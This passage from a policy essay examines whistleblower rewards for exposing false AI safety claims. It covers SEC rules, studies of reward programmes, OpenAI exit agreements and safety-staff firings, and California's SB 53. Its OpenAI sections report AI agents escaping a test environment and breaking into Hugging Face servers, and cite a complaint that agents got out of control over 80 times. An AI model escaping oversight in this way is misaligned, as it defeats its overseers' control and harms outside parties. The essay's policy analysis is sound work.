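Under this reasoning, an AI developer that writes "we take safety extremely seriously" would probably be safe from liability, but one that writes "we completed all 200 tasks before release" might not be, even in material for customers. However, Engelmayer decided only that the claim could go ahead, and the SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025. A similar tip today might therefore have a good legal argument behind it and still not interest the agency.

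Materiality would depend partly on how much a false safety claim could harm the developer's business. If the truth might lead a government to restrict its best model, or large customers to leave, a reasonable investor would want to know. Stan reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus about risks from American government action, which suggests that the company considers these risks important. But a developer that openly warns of catastrophic risks can argue that its investors accepted them.

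That argument has limits. In a 2023 case against Facebook, the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. By the same reasoning, a warning that "our safety tests may be incomplete" might not protect a developer that knew its test had crashed.

SEC tips are confidential, so employees may have filed complaints about AI safety claims that the public doesn't know about. The best-known complaints about a technology company's safety statements came from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, in 2021. With help from lawyers, she sent the SEC at least eight complaints that compared the company's public statements with its internal research on subjects such as hate speech and harm to teenagers. An engineer could similarly compare a prospectus with a test log, and would have far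 less research to interpret.

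## Whether payment brings more reports and less fraud

Agencies announce how much they pay whistleblowers, but the totals don't show how many recipients would have reported without the money. To find out, researchers have compared places or companies where rewards increased with others where they didn't. They have also run experiments that offered a reward to only some participants. In a short survey of this work, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd call the evidence "rather encouraging". Spagnolo co-wrote some of this work, including the model by Buccirossi and colleagues, but most of the other studies also suggest that payment brings more reports. There is less evidence that it reduces fraud. None of these researchers studied employees of AI companies.

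### Court rulings that raised rewards

The False Claims Act applies across the United States, but each regional appeals court interprets it for the trial courts in its area. Three rulings made suing more lucrative in some areas than in others. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ended the Justice Department's power to block settlements in cases it had declined to join. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit let whistleblowers recover more than the damages claimed in their original complaint. In 2007 the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

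*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) treated these rulings as a natural experiment. Using 5,138 suits from 1994 to 2012, it measured how filings changed in the affected courts after each ruling and subtracted the change in other courts. It counted the Ninth Circuit as affected only until 2001, when that court let defendants challenge triple damages as excessive fines.

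Relators filed 6.9% more suits in the affected courts. The average trial court received about three suits a year, so this is roughly one extra suit per court every five years. Relators can often choose where to sue, but filings did not fall elsewhere, so relators were probably not just moving their cases. The rulings only raised existing rewards, and a new reward could have a much larger effect.

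The extra suits seem to have been no weaker than usual. The Justice Department's investigations took 36.5% longer, which Dey and colleagues interpret as a sign of more valuable information. The shares of suits that the department joined and that ended in a settlement each rose by about three percentage points. But the 1994 ruling may have raised both shares even if the suits were no better. Without the department's veto, relators and companies could settle more easily, and Dey and colleagues point out that the department might have joined more cases to prevent collusive deals.

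The study also addresses the complaint that rewards lead employees to bypass their managers. Of the 1,666 employees whose court documents the researchers read, 897 (54%) had reported the problem internally before suing. Higher rewards did not noticeably change that share, and the estimate makes a drop of more than about 1.5 percentage points unlikely. Like the SEC's figures, these leave out employees whose companies fixed the problem.

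### Accounting fraud after Dodd-Frank

More reports do not necessarily mean less fraud. The SEC's programme is hard to evaluate because it covered all listed companies at once, but Berger and Lee found a comparison group in a 2022 study. Before Dodd-Frank, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own false claims acts broad enough to cover financial fraud. If a state's pension fund owned shares in a company that falsified its accounts, a whistleblower could potentially sue on the state's behalf and earn a reward. Companies whose shares these funds held therefore already had some reason to fear paid whistleblowers, so Dodd-Frank should have changed less for them.

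Because undiscovered fraud can't be counted, Berger and Lee used the F-score, which estimates from a company's published accounts how likely it is to have manipulated them. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work* reports that they analysed more than 1,800 companies between 2008 and 2014. After Dodd-Frank took effect, the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12–22% at the newly exposed companies, relative to the others. If about 11% of large listed companies commit fraud, a 17% reduction would prevent fraud at roughly one company in 50.

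A lower F-score shows only that a company's accounts look less suspicious. Managers may have stopped cheating, or they may have found methods that the score misses. Dodd-Frank also added protection against retaliation, so the reward may not explain the whole fall. But F-scores also fell by about 11.5% when companies became exposed to the state acts, and they fell further where whistleblowers had stronger financial incentives. This pattern makes it more likely that the rewards had an effect.

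The link through pension funds is the weakest part of the design. Many managers may not have known that a state fund's shareholding exposed them to such a lawsuit. If so, Dodd-Frank was nearly as new to them as to everyone else, and something other than whistleblowing might explain the difference. A second study, by Wiedman and Zhu, also found an improvement using a different measure of suspicious accounting, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018).

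Researchers could not use company accounts to study false AI safety claims, but Berger and Lee's explanation could apply to AI. They argue that even honest managers tighten controls, because they don't know what their staff have seen and want to find any fraud before a whistleblower reports it. An executive at an AI developer might likewise ask to see the test log before signing a safety claim. Very large rewards could instead make managers more secretive, as they do in the model Texas McCombs describes.

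### Medicare spending after a lawsuit

*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) measured fraud more directly, using payments by Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. It covers four groups of successful whistleblower suits, each with settlements of over $100 million. For each group, Leder-Luis combined other kinds of Medicare spending, or spending at other hospitals, into a comparison that had followed a similar path before the first suit. The estimated saving is the gap between actual spending and this comparison over the next five years.

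| What the whistleblowers alleged | Settlements | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals manipulated extra payments for very costly patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion |
| The maker of Botox promoted unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million |
| Hospitals kept patients in overnight for a spine procedure that did not require it | $214 million | $281 million |
| Hospitals admitted patients who did not need to stay | $172 million | $1.2 billion |
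| Total | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion |

The total saving is ten times the settlements, but over 90% of it comes from the first row. The other three groups together saved about $1.4 billion, compared with settlements of just under $1 billion. In the Botox case, spending rose slightly, perhaps because regulators approved the drug for migraines about two months after the settlement.

The large figure in the first row depends on how fast the extra payments would have grown without the lawsuits. If spending in all four groups had stayed flat, the total saving would be $5.6 billion. Another version of the analysis gives $27.6 billion. Leder-Luis also says the formula that hospitals exploited was in use before 2004, so a change in Medicare's rules may explain part of the fall. Even the lowest estimate is far above the cost to the government, which spent less than $108.5 million on health-care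 whistleblower suits in 2018.

These results show that a big, successful lawsuit can stop a profitable kind of fraud, including at companies that nobody sued. They don't show what would have happened without rewards, because the government might have discovered some of these frauds itself. Four of the largest cases also provide little evidence about the effects of an ordinary suit.

Leder-Luis points out a flaw in the law, which gives a relator a share of what the government has already lost but nothing for the future losses that the suit prevents. The flaw would be worse for AI safety claims, since most of the harm from an unfinished test may come later.

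The same formula gives relators a reason to wait while losses grow, although the rule favouring the first person to sue encourages them to hurry. In experiments by Scheetz and Wall, office workers and managers who knew about Dodd-Frank awards seemed more inclined to delay reporting. Interviews suggested that some were unsure whether the $1 million threshold applied to the fraud or to the sanctions. The experiments measured intentions rather than real reports, but in AI, such a delay could allow a developer to release its model while an engineer waited for the case to become more valuable.

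### What relators say about their motives, and what they lose

Whistleblowers tend to play down the role of money. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers’ Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, studied relators who had successfully sued drug companies. They selected 17 cases that settled between January 2001 and March 2009, with total recoveries of over $6 billion, and identified 42 whistleblowers (Bankhead, 2010). They interviewed 26 of them, including 22 employees of the companies, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Whistleblowers Report Substantial Stresses, Limited Support When Helping Expose Health Care Fraud*.

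The relators said ethics mattered more to them than money. Fierce Pharma's article on the *NEJM* study lists integrity and fear of their own legal liability among the motives. Nearly all the insiders had first tried to fix the problem within the company, and few had originally planned to sue.

About 82% of the insiders said their employers had put pressure on them for reporting, for example by firing, intimidating or blacklisting them, according to HealthDay's *For Drug Company Whistleblowers, Hardship Often Follows* (2010). Cases typically took five years to settle, and in that time relators often could not find another job and heard little from the government about its investigation (Arab News' *Money not major incentive for whistle-blowers*).

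These interviews do not show that rewards are unnecessary. Every relator in the sample had won, and someone who has just received a large award has a reason to emphasise conscience. An employee with moral reasons to report can still be unable to afford it without the prospect of an award. Like Beri and Baker's cases, the interviews leave out people who stayed silent.

Dey and colleagues found smaller long-term losses in a much larger group. They used public records to compare up to 1,168 whistleblowers with coworkers of the same sex and a similar age and position. The whistleblowers' income was about $5,500–6,500 a year lower than their coworkers' one, five and ten years after they sued. The researchers compared this loss with an average expected award of about $140,000, which the whistleblower receives after about four years.

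Both figures probably make suing look more attractive than it is. The researchers inferred each person's income from the typical income in their neighbourhood, so they would miss a large pay cut if the person stayed in the same house. A few huge cases also raise the average award. In Leder-Luis's data on 5,967 suits, the average award among cases that courts did not dismiss was nearly $3 million, but the median was about $229,000. Only about a third of the suits ended in the government's favour.

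### Whether money drives out conscience

An old objection to rewards is that payment spoils the moral reason for reporting. Someone who would have spoken up out of duty may feel like a paid informer if offered a reward.

The decision rule in the first section can express this. Suppose that offering a reward reduces the moral satisfaction of reporting, m, by an amount k. The reward then makes an employee more willing to report only if

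p × s × F > k

The left side is the expected award. In the first section's example, it was $1 million and m was $100,000, so the reward would still help even if it destroyed all the employee's moral satisfaction. A small payment is riskier, because an expected award of $5,000 could easily be worth less than the satisfaction it destroys.

Feldman and Lobel's *The incentives matrix* (2010) provides some evidence that monetary rewards lead to less reporting in some cases. The evidence comes from surveys that asked people how they would respond to imaginary cases of illegal conduct. But people do not always know what they would do, and experiments with real money can test the effect of rewards better.

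Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran such an experiment with 471 students at a Californian university. Some formed firms of a manager and two employees, and others played members of the public. A manager could double the firm's shared earnings by breaking the law, which cost each member of the public $1. The researchers asked every employee in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In half of the conditions, employees who reported also received a $5 reward.

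The researchers also varied whether members of the public knew that law-breaking cost them money, and whether they could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The table shows the share of employees willing to report.

| Condition | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of the harm, no messages | 19% | 59% |
| Public unaware of the harm, messages allowed | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of the harm, no messages | 23% | 21% |
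| Public aware of the harm, messages allowed | 18% | 57% |

The reward greatly increased reporting in three of the four conditions. An unfinished safety test most resembles the conditions in the first two rows, because people outside the company don't know about the risk. In those conditions, employees were about 16 percentage points less willing to report if the public could judge them, which is an argument for keeping whistleblowers' names secret.

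The reward had no effect in the third row, and Butler and colleagues suspect it may have displaced moral motives there. Each figure comes from only 20 to 34 employees, so this result could be due to chance. More importantly, the employees were students who risked $2.50 rather than their careers.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether rewards prevent wrongdoing, because only about 8% of the 103 managers broke the law. Fewer did so when employees could earn a reward, but the difference could be due to chance. Butler and colleagues also describe a bribery experiment by Abbink and Wu, in which rewards combined with amnesty strongly deterred one-off bribes but were much less effective when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly. The repeated case may be closer to that of a safety team, whose members may work together for years.

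The best evidence that payment can backfire comes from Afghanistan. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, surveyed 2,040 school employees by phone and asked which colleagues had been absent from work. Fiorin offered a random half of them money for each absent colleague they named. Some participants were told that the education ministry might see their answers and punish the absentees, while others were promised that it would not.

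When punishment was possible, 15% of employees offered no reward reported someone, compared with 10% of those offered one. When nobody could be punished, the reward raised reporting from 6% to 12%. People evidently wanted the money, but not when earning it meant harming a colleague. In a later survey, 42% of employees said reporting without a reward was wrong, and 69% said reporting for a reward was wrong.

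This is a large field experiment with real employees, so advocates of rewards should take it seriously. Its results might not apply to AI companies, for two reasons. The participants were naming individual colleagues, often in small, close-knit communities, whereas American awards mostly come from penalties on companies. The payments were also far smaller than the hundreds of thousands of dollars that a successful relator might receive. Still, an engineer who reports an unfinished test may also end the career of the colleague who wrote it up as complete. Fiorin found that rewards backfired only in schools where most employees disapproved of paid reporting. A survey could show how common that view is among staff at AI developers.

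Coworkers' opinions also matter after the report. Butler and colleagues deliberately left these opinions out of their experiment, but *Who Gets Stitches?* (Sommerfeldt, 2025) examines how rewarding whistleblowers and protecting their identities affect people's later willingness to work with others.

### Why the best policy depends on motive

Butler and colleagues cite a 2009 model by the economists Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur, in which the best policy depends on why people report. The first section's rule can illustrate the idea if we separate two moral motives. Some people want to have spoken up, whatever happens next. Others want to stop the harm, and they achieve that only if the report succeeds. If h is the value an employee places on stopping the harm, the employee reports when

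p × (s × F + h) + m > C

Suppose there is no award, C is $800,000, m is $100,000 and h is $2 million. If the report has a 10% chance of success, the left side is $300,000 and the employee stays silent. If a more capable agency raises that chance to 40%, the left side is $900,000 and the employee reports without any payment. An employee who has the same m but doesn't care about the outcome would still need an award or better protection.

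Fiorin's results suggest that many people care about the outcome of their reports. Without payment, employees were more than twice as likely to report an absence if the ministry might act on the report. This adds to the case for an agency that can read a test log, because such an agency would also attract reports from employees who mainly want the developer to finish the test.

A government could also try to preserve the moral motive by changing who gets the money. Kelly, Lennard and Tian studied "prosocial" rewards, which leave the whistleblower personally worse off than cash would. These rewards increased people's willingness to report within a company, and did so no less than cash did. Wealthy staff might like to send an award to charity, but that would not help an employee who needed to replace a lost salary.

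### Whether rewards attract invented claims

The other common objection is that people will lie to win an award. In a simplified version of the trade-off in *A theory of whistleblower rewards*, a government should keep raising the reward as long as

T × B > N × H

where T is the number of extra true reports that the increase brings, B is the benefit of each, N is the number of extra false reports, and H is the harm that each of those does. Suppose an increase brings ten more true reports worth $2 million each and 30 false ones that cost $500,000 each. The benefit is $20 million and the harm is $15 million, so the increase is worthwhile. If the next increase brings only two more true reports and another 30 false ones, the government should not make it.

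The available evidence suggests that N is fairly small. In Dey and colleagues' study, higher rewards did not reduce the share of suits that settled, though the 1994 ruling makes that result hard to interpret. Fiorin checked accuracy more directly by comparing reports with the results of unannounced visits to the schools. Employees who were absent during a visit were three times as likely to be reported as those who were present, and paying for reports did not make them less accurate. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, employees could only report managers who had broken the law, so it provides no evidence about N.

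Fewer than 30% of the suits in Dey and colleagues' data ended in a settlement, so most relators failed. Some had weak evidence, and others may have honestly misunderstood the law or what they had seen, so failure doesn't show that they lied. Such suits still cost the company and the government money, so H matters even if nobody fabricates a claim.

A programme's design affects how many bad claims an agency has to read. Casey and Niblett model this by comparing qui tam lawsuits with Dodd-Frank's system of tips to an agency. They argue that a good system must keep valuable information from getting lost among poor reports. Suing takes money and a lawyer's time, which should discourage the mass filing that burdens the SEC.

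The risk also depends on what the employee alleges. If an engineer falsely says that a safety test stopped after 120 of its 200 tasks, the developer can produce the log for the other 80. It would have more trouble disproving a claim that its managers "did not take safety seriously". A reward for exposing specific false statements about procedure would therefore be harder to abuse than a reward for reporting unsafe AI in general.

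## What insiders exposed at OpenAI, and what happened to them

The best evidence of what AI employees risk by speaking up comes from people who have done it, and the fullest public record of such cases is about OpenAI. Since 2024, its staff have disputed several of the company's statements about its safety work, usually through the press and with no prospect of an award.

### A promise of computing power

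In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Outsiders could not check whether it did, but the researchers who asked for computing time knew how much they received.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Several people who knew the team's work told reporters that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and never given it anything close to 20%.

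Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. In August 2024 Altman restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. The restated pledge is easier to keep because "safety efforts" could include work OpenAI would do anyway, such as teaching a chatbot to refuse rude requests.

Whether OpenAI broke the original promise depends on how one reads it. If the company had 100 units of computing power in July 2023, the team may have expected 20 units from the first day, but 20 units over four years could also mean 5 a year, or almost nothing until 2026. A researcher with a folder of refused requests could have shown that the team got very little in its first ten months, but this would not have shown that OpenAI had made a false statement. Breaking up the team is stronger evidence against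 the company, but an employee alleging fraud would still have to show that OpenAI did not intend to keep the promise when it made it.

### One week of testing

In 2023 OpenAI and other developers promised the White House that they would test new models for serious risks before releasing them. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed this testing into one week for GPT-4o, which it had released that May. Three people told the newspaper that safety staff had felt pressure to meet the launch date. One said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

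OpenAI responded that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An anonymous member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but agreed that the schedule was tight.

Both accounts could be true. Nobody said that the tests were unfinished, and OpenAI had not promised to spend a set number of days on them. The engineer in the earlier example can point to 80 missing tasks, but an employee who thinks a week was too short has only an opinion about the quality of the testing.

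Neither dispute would likely have earned anyone an award. The promise to the White House was voluntary, so breaking it would not by itself have led to a fine. Both claims were also probably too loosely worded for an easy securities case.

### The exit agreements

Many former OpenAI employees could not discuss such matters. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that the company gave departing employees a contract that banned them from criticising it for life. The ban covered even criticism based on public information, and they could not mention that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

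Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign and so remained free to speak. He expected to lose equity worth nearly $2 million, which he put at about 85% of his family's net worth. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, later said he had signed only to keep his vested equity. The clause kept him silent for a year, so a study of people who spoke out in that year would have missed him.

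Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with such terms and his signature. The signature weakens his account, though it doesn't prove he had read every clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees it was releasing them from the ban on criticism, so Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity.

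Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, and that any developer could still write a similar contract. They think a court might refuse to enforce one against a genuine whistleblower. But few employees would want to risk being sued to find out, so even an unenforceable clause can keep them quiet.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, insiders published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They asked developers to stop using contracts and equity to prevent criticism. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and independent experts, and asked companies not to punish people who went public after that had failed. They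 argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was too narrow because it focuses on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline. A week earlier it had announced a new Safety and Security Committee, which included many of its own directors, according to VentureBeat.

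Platformer fairly complained that the signatories offered few details. The letter contains no accusation that a reader could check against a log. But the signatories said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking freely, which, if true, would explain why the letter is vague.

### The complaint to the SEC

A few weeks later, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They relied on Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such contact.

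The SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs for discussing the matter without permission. The SEC knew of no employee whom the warning had silenced.

The rule also applies to private companies. In September 2023 the SEC enforced it against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy technology company. Monolith's exit agreements expressly allowed former employees to report to the government but made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC treated this waiver as an obstacle to reporting, and Monolith paid $225,000. In the first section's decision rule, such a waiver sets the award share, s, to zero, so only the moral motive is left to outweigh the cost.

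According to The Washington Post, the complaint against OpenAI made a similar allegation about awards. It also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that the ban on criticism made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed the ban from its exit paperwork.

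The SEC does not appear to have brought a public case against OpenAI over the agreements. It investigates confidentially, so the lack of news is weak evidence about the merits of the complaint. The complaint had more visible effects in Congress, where Senator Chuck Grassley pressed OpenAI about the agreements and, in 2025, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Bullock and Arnold credit the wider controversy over the exit paperwork with persuading lawmakers that a new law was necessary.

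Even a successful complaint might have paid nothing, because a penalty the size of Monolith's is well below the $1 million required for an SEC award. But penalties can be larger. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in the same month as Monolith, also over agreements that discouraged reporting, and an award of 10–30% of that would be $1–3 million.

Rule 21F-17 covers communication with the SEC about securities law, so it would not help an employee who showed a test log to a journalist or an outside safety group. Contact with people outside the company was central to OpenAI's best-known dismissals.

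### Dismissals before October 2026

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that he had sent a safety document to three outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that a memo criticising its security was a major reason it fired him instead of warning him. thezvi cautions in *OpenAI #8* that this is only Aschenbrenner's side. OpenAI said in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

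In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, according to *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot’s “adult mode” reportedly fired* (Ropek, 2026). She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI says it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, an allegation she calls "absolutely false" (Landymore, *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*). As far as anyone has reported, she had not accused OpenAI of making a false safety claim. Her case is relevant mainly because outsiders have no good way to tell which account is true.

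### The three dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, had six days of access, and that critics thought this was too little.

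On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI first said it had fired the three because they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

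The three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety bodies on October 8. They denied leaking concerns to the news site The Information about how hard OpenAI's new Astra model was to monitor, and denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each has also described the reason OpenAI gave. Balesni's account is in Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by advocates for AI whistleblowers.

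| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | Employee's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Safety researcher and METR's technical contact | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes |
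| Mikita Balesni | Researcher on keeping AI models open to monitoring | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Korbak says that OpenAI gave him the reason orally, not in writing, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

The next day OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust". It said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). A spokesperson told TechCrunch that an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a summary of the press coverage, adds that a research leader praised the three in an internal memo and agreed with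 the recommendations in their letter. OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or the policies at issue.

The timing fits both accounts. All three had posted publicly in September about safety or about slowing AI development, and METR had published its report on the Hugging Face attack in late August. But The Information's article appeared on September 1, and a month-long search for its source might well have finished around the end of September. The different reasons could be pretexts, or they could equally be what an investigator would find after going through the messages of everyone who might have talked.

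OpenAI's treatment of other people who did the same things would be better evidence. The dismissals would look much more like retaliation if colleagues who had raised no concerns kept their jobs after speaking freely to METR or opening the wrong email. Only OpenAI has those records, and a court could order it to produce them only if somebody sued.

The three might find it hard to sue as whistleblowers. Nolan quotes a preliminary view that Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who co-wrote *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, gave before the three had told their side. Bullock said existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He added that disclosures to outside safety groups probably should not be protected. Korbak could answer that OpenAI had assigned him to talk to METR, but that would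 do more to help him dispute the alleged misconduct than to make him a whistleblower. It is also unclear whether any of the three had accused OpenAI of a false statement before it dismissed them.

None of them appears to have sued OpenAI by early December 2026. Representative Greg Casar said the company seemed to be firing whistleblowers and promised to demand an explanation.

### California's lawsuit

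On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit concerns the kind of statement that a reward would be meant to expose, but it does not seek to give the three their jobs back.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

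OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI developer has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the attack, OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

Bullock and Arnold doubted in 2025 that publicly misrepresenting safety tests was clearly illegal. Bonta argues that it can violate California's law against unfair and deceptive business practices, even if the company has not misled investors or sold the model to the government. No court has ruled on that yet. A large and visible attack also helped Bonta.

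He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. An employee with the monitoring logs could be extremely useful to him, but the law he is using would give that employee no share of the penalties, even if California won $100 million.

### What speaking up costs

These disputes help estimate C, the cost of reporting in the first section's decision rule. With $2 million of equity at stake and the other figures in that section's example unchanged, the employee would report only if the sanction exceeded $95 million.

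OpenAI's retreat in 2024 concerned vested equity. An employee who is fired still normally loses whatever has not vested. An engineer with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would lose $3 million if fired after one year. The loss is larger at a company whose value is rising fast, but a whistleblower's award depends on the fine, not the share price.

Staying anonymous doesn't fully protect a whistleblower from losing money either. If exposing a false safety claim lowers the company's value by 5%, an employee with $2 million in equity loses $100,000 on paper, even if nobody learns who reported it. Colleagues lose money too, which gives them a reason to resent the source.

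Confidentiality duties raise C by different amounts depending on whom the employee tells. The engineer with the crashed test has fairly good legal protection for taking the log to the SEC as evidence that the company misled investors. Giving the same log to METR without permission could get the engineer fired with no legal remedy, even though METR's staff would probably understand it much faster than the SEC's. A government award would at least give employees a reason to choose the safer route.

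That route works less well for people on small teams. Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Records of who opened a particular test log could narrow the possible sources to three or four. Someone in Korbak's position would be even easier to identify, because a company that saw inside information in METR's work would look first at METR's main contact.

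Dismissals can also raise C for everyone who remains, whatever the company's motive. Suppose the engineer with $3 million of unvested equity thought in September that reporting carried a 20% risk of dismissal. If October's events raised that estimate to 40%, the expected loss would double from $600,000 to $1.2 million. With a 10% chance of success and a 20% share of the sanction, the sanction would have to be $30 million larger to make up the difference. Wang has told remaining staff they could be next "without being told why". OpenAI could limit the increase in C by explaining which rules the three broke, though it may have legal or security reasons not to.

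Employees at Anthropic seem to have been less afraid in September 2026. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned after four months to warn that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and gave up his equity to do it. Much of that equity had probably not vested after so short a time. Several current employees then publicly agreed with him under their own names, whereas OpenAI's current staff had signed the "Right to Warn" letter anonymously.

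Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some exit agreements, and said in July 2024 that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. Its employees who agreed with Coxon took a smaller risk than it might seem, because Anthropic itself warns that AI could be catastrophic, and they did not have to reveal a confidential document or accuse the company of lying. An engineer who produced a log showing that Anthropic had falsely claimed to finish a test would be doing both, and no public case shows how the company would respond.

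## California's SB 53 and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act: protection without payment

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, protects employees who report certain false AI safety claims. It also made many of those claims illegal, even if they never reach an investor or a government buyer. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would protect AI whistleblowers nationwide but, like SB 53, offers them no award.

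### What SB 53 forbids

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and have extra duties. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its tests for catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

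A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. Both bans cover statements to any audience, including blog posts. Bullock and Arnold were unsure whether a developer could legally misrepresent its safety tests in public, but most such statements by large developers in California are now illegal.

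Suppose a large developer's framework requires the 200-task test before release. The run crashes after 120 tasks, but the company releases the model and reports that the test is complete. It has broken the law twice, by failing to follow its framework and by making a false report.

The ban on false statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who relied on a convincing test report could probably use this exception, but one who had ignored news of the crash might not, even if they believed the statement. The text does not specify whose good faith counts if a manager knew the truth and the executive who signed the statement did not.

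However, the exception does not cover the duty to follow the framework. The company could owe a penalty for skipping the last 80 tasks even if its executives believed that the test was finished. The engineer's log might be enough to prove that violation without evidence of what the executives knew.

The law does not define "materially". The developer could argue that 120 tasks were enough to reveal any serious danger, so calling the test complete misled nobody about anything important. Judges have tests for what matters to an investor or a government buyer, but they will have to work out what matters to the general public.

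Vague wording would be a problem here too. A developer can also change its framework as long as it publishes and explains the new version within 30 days, so it could shorten a test in March and announce the change in April.

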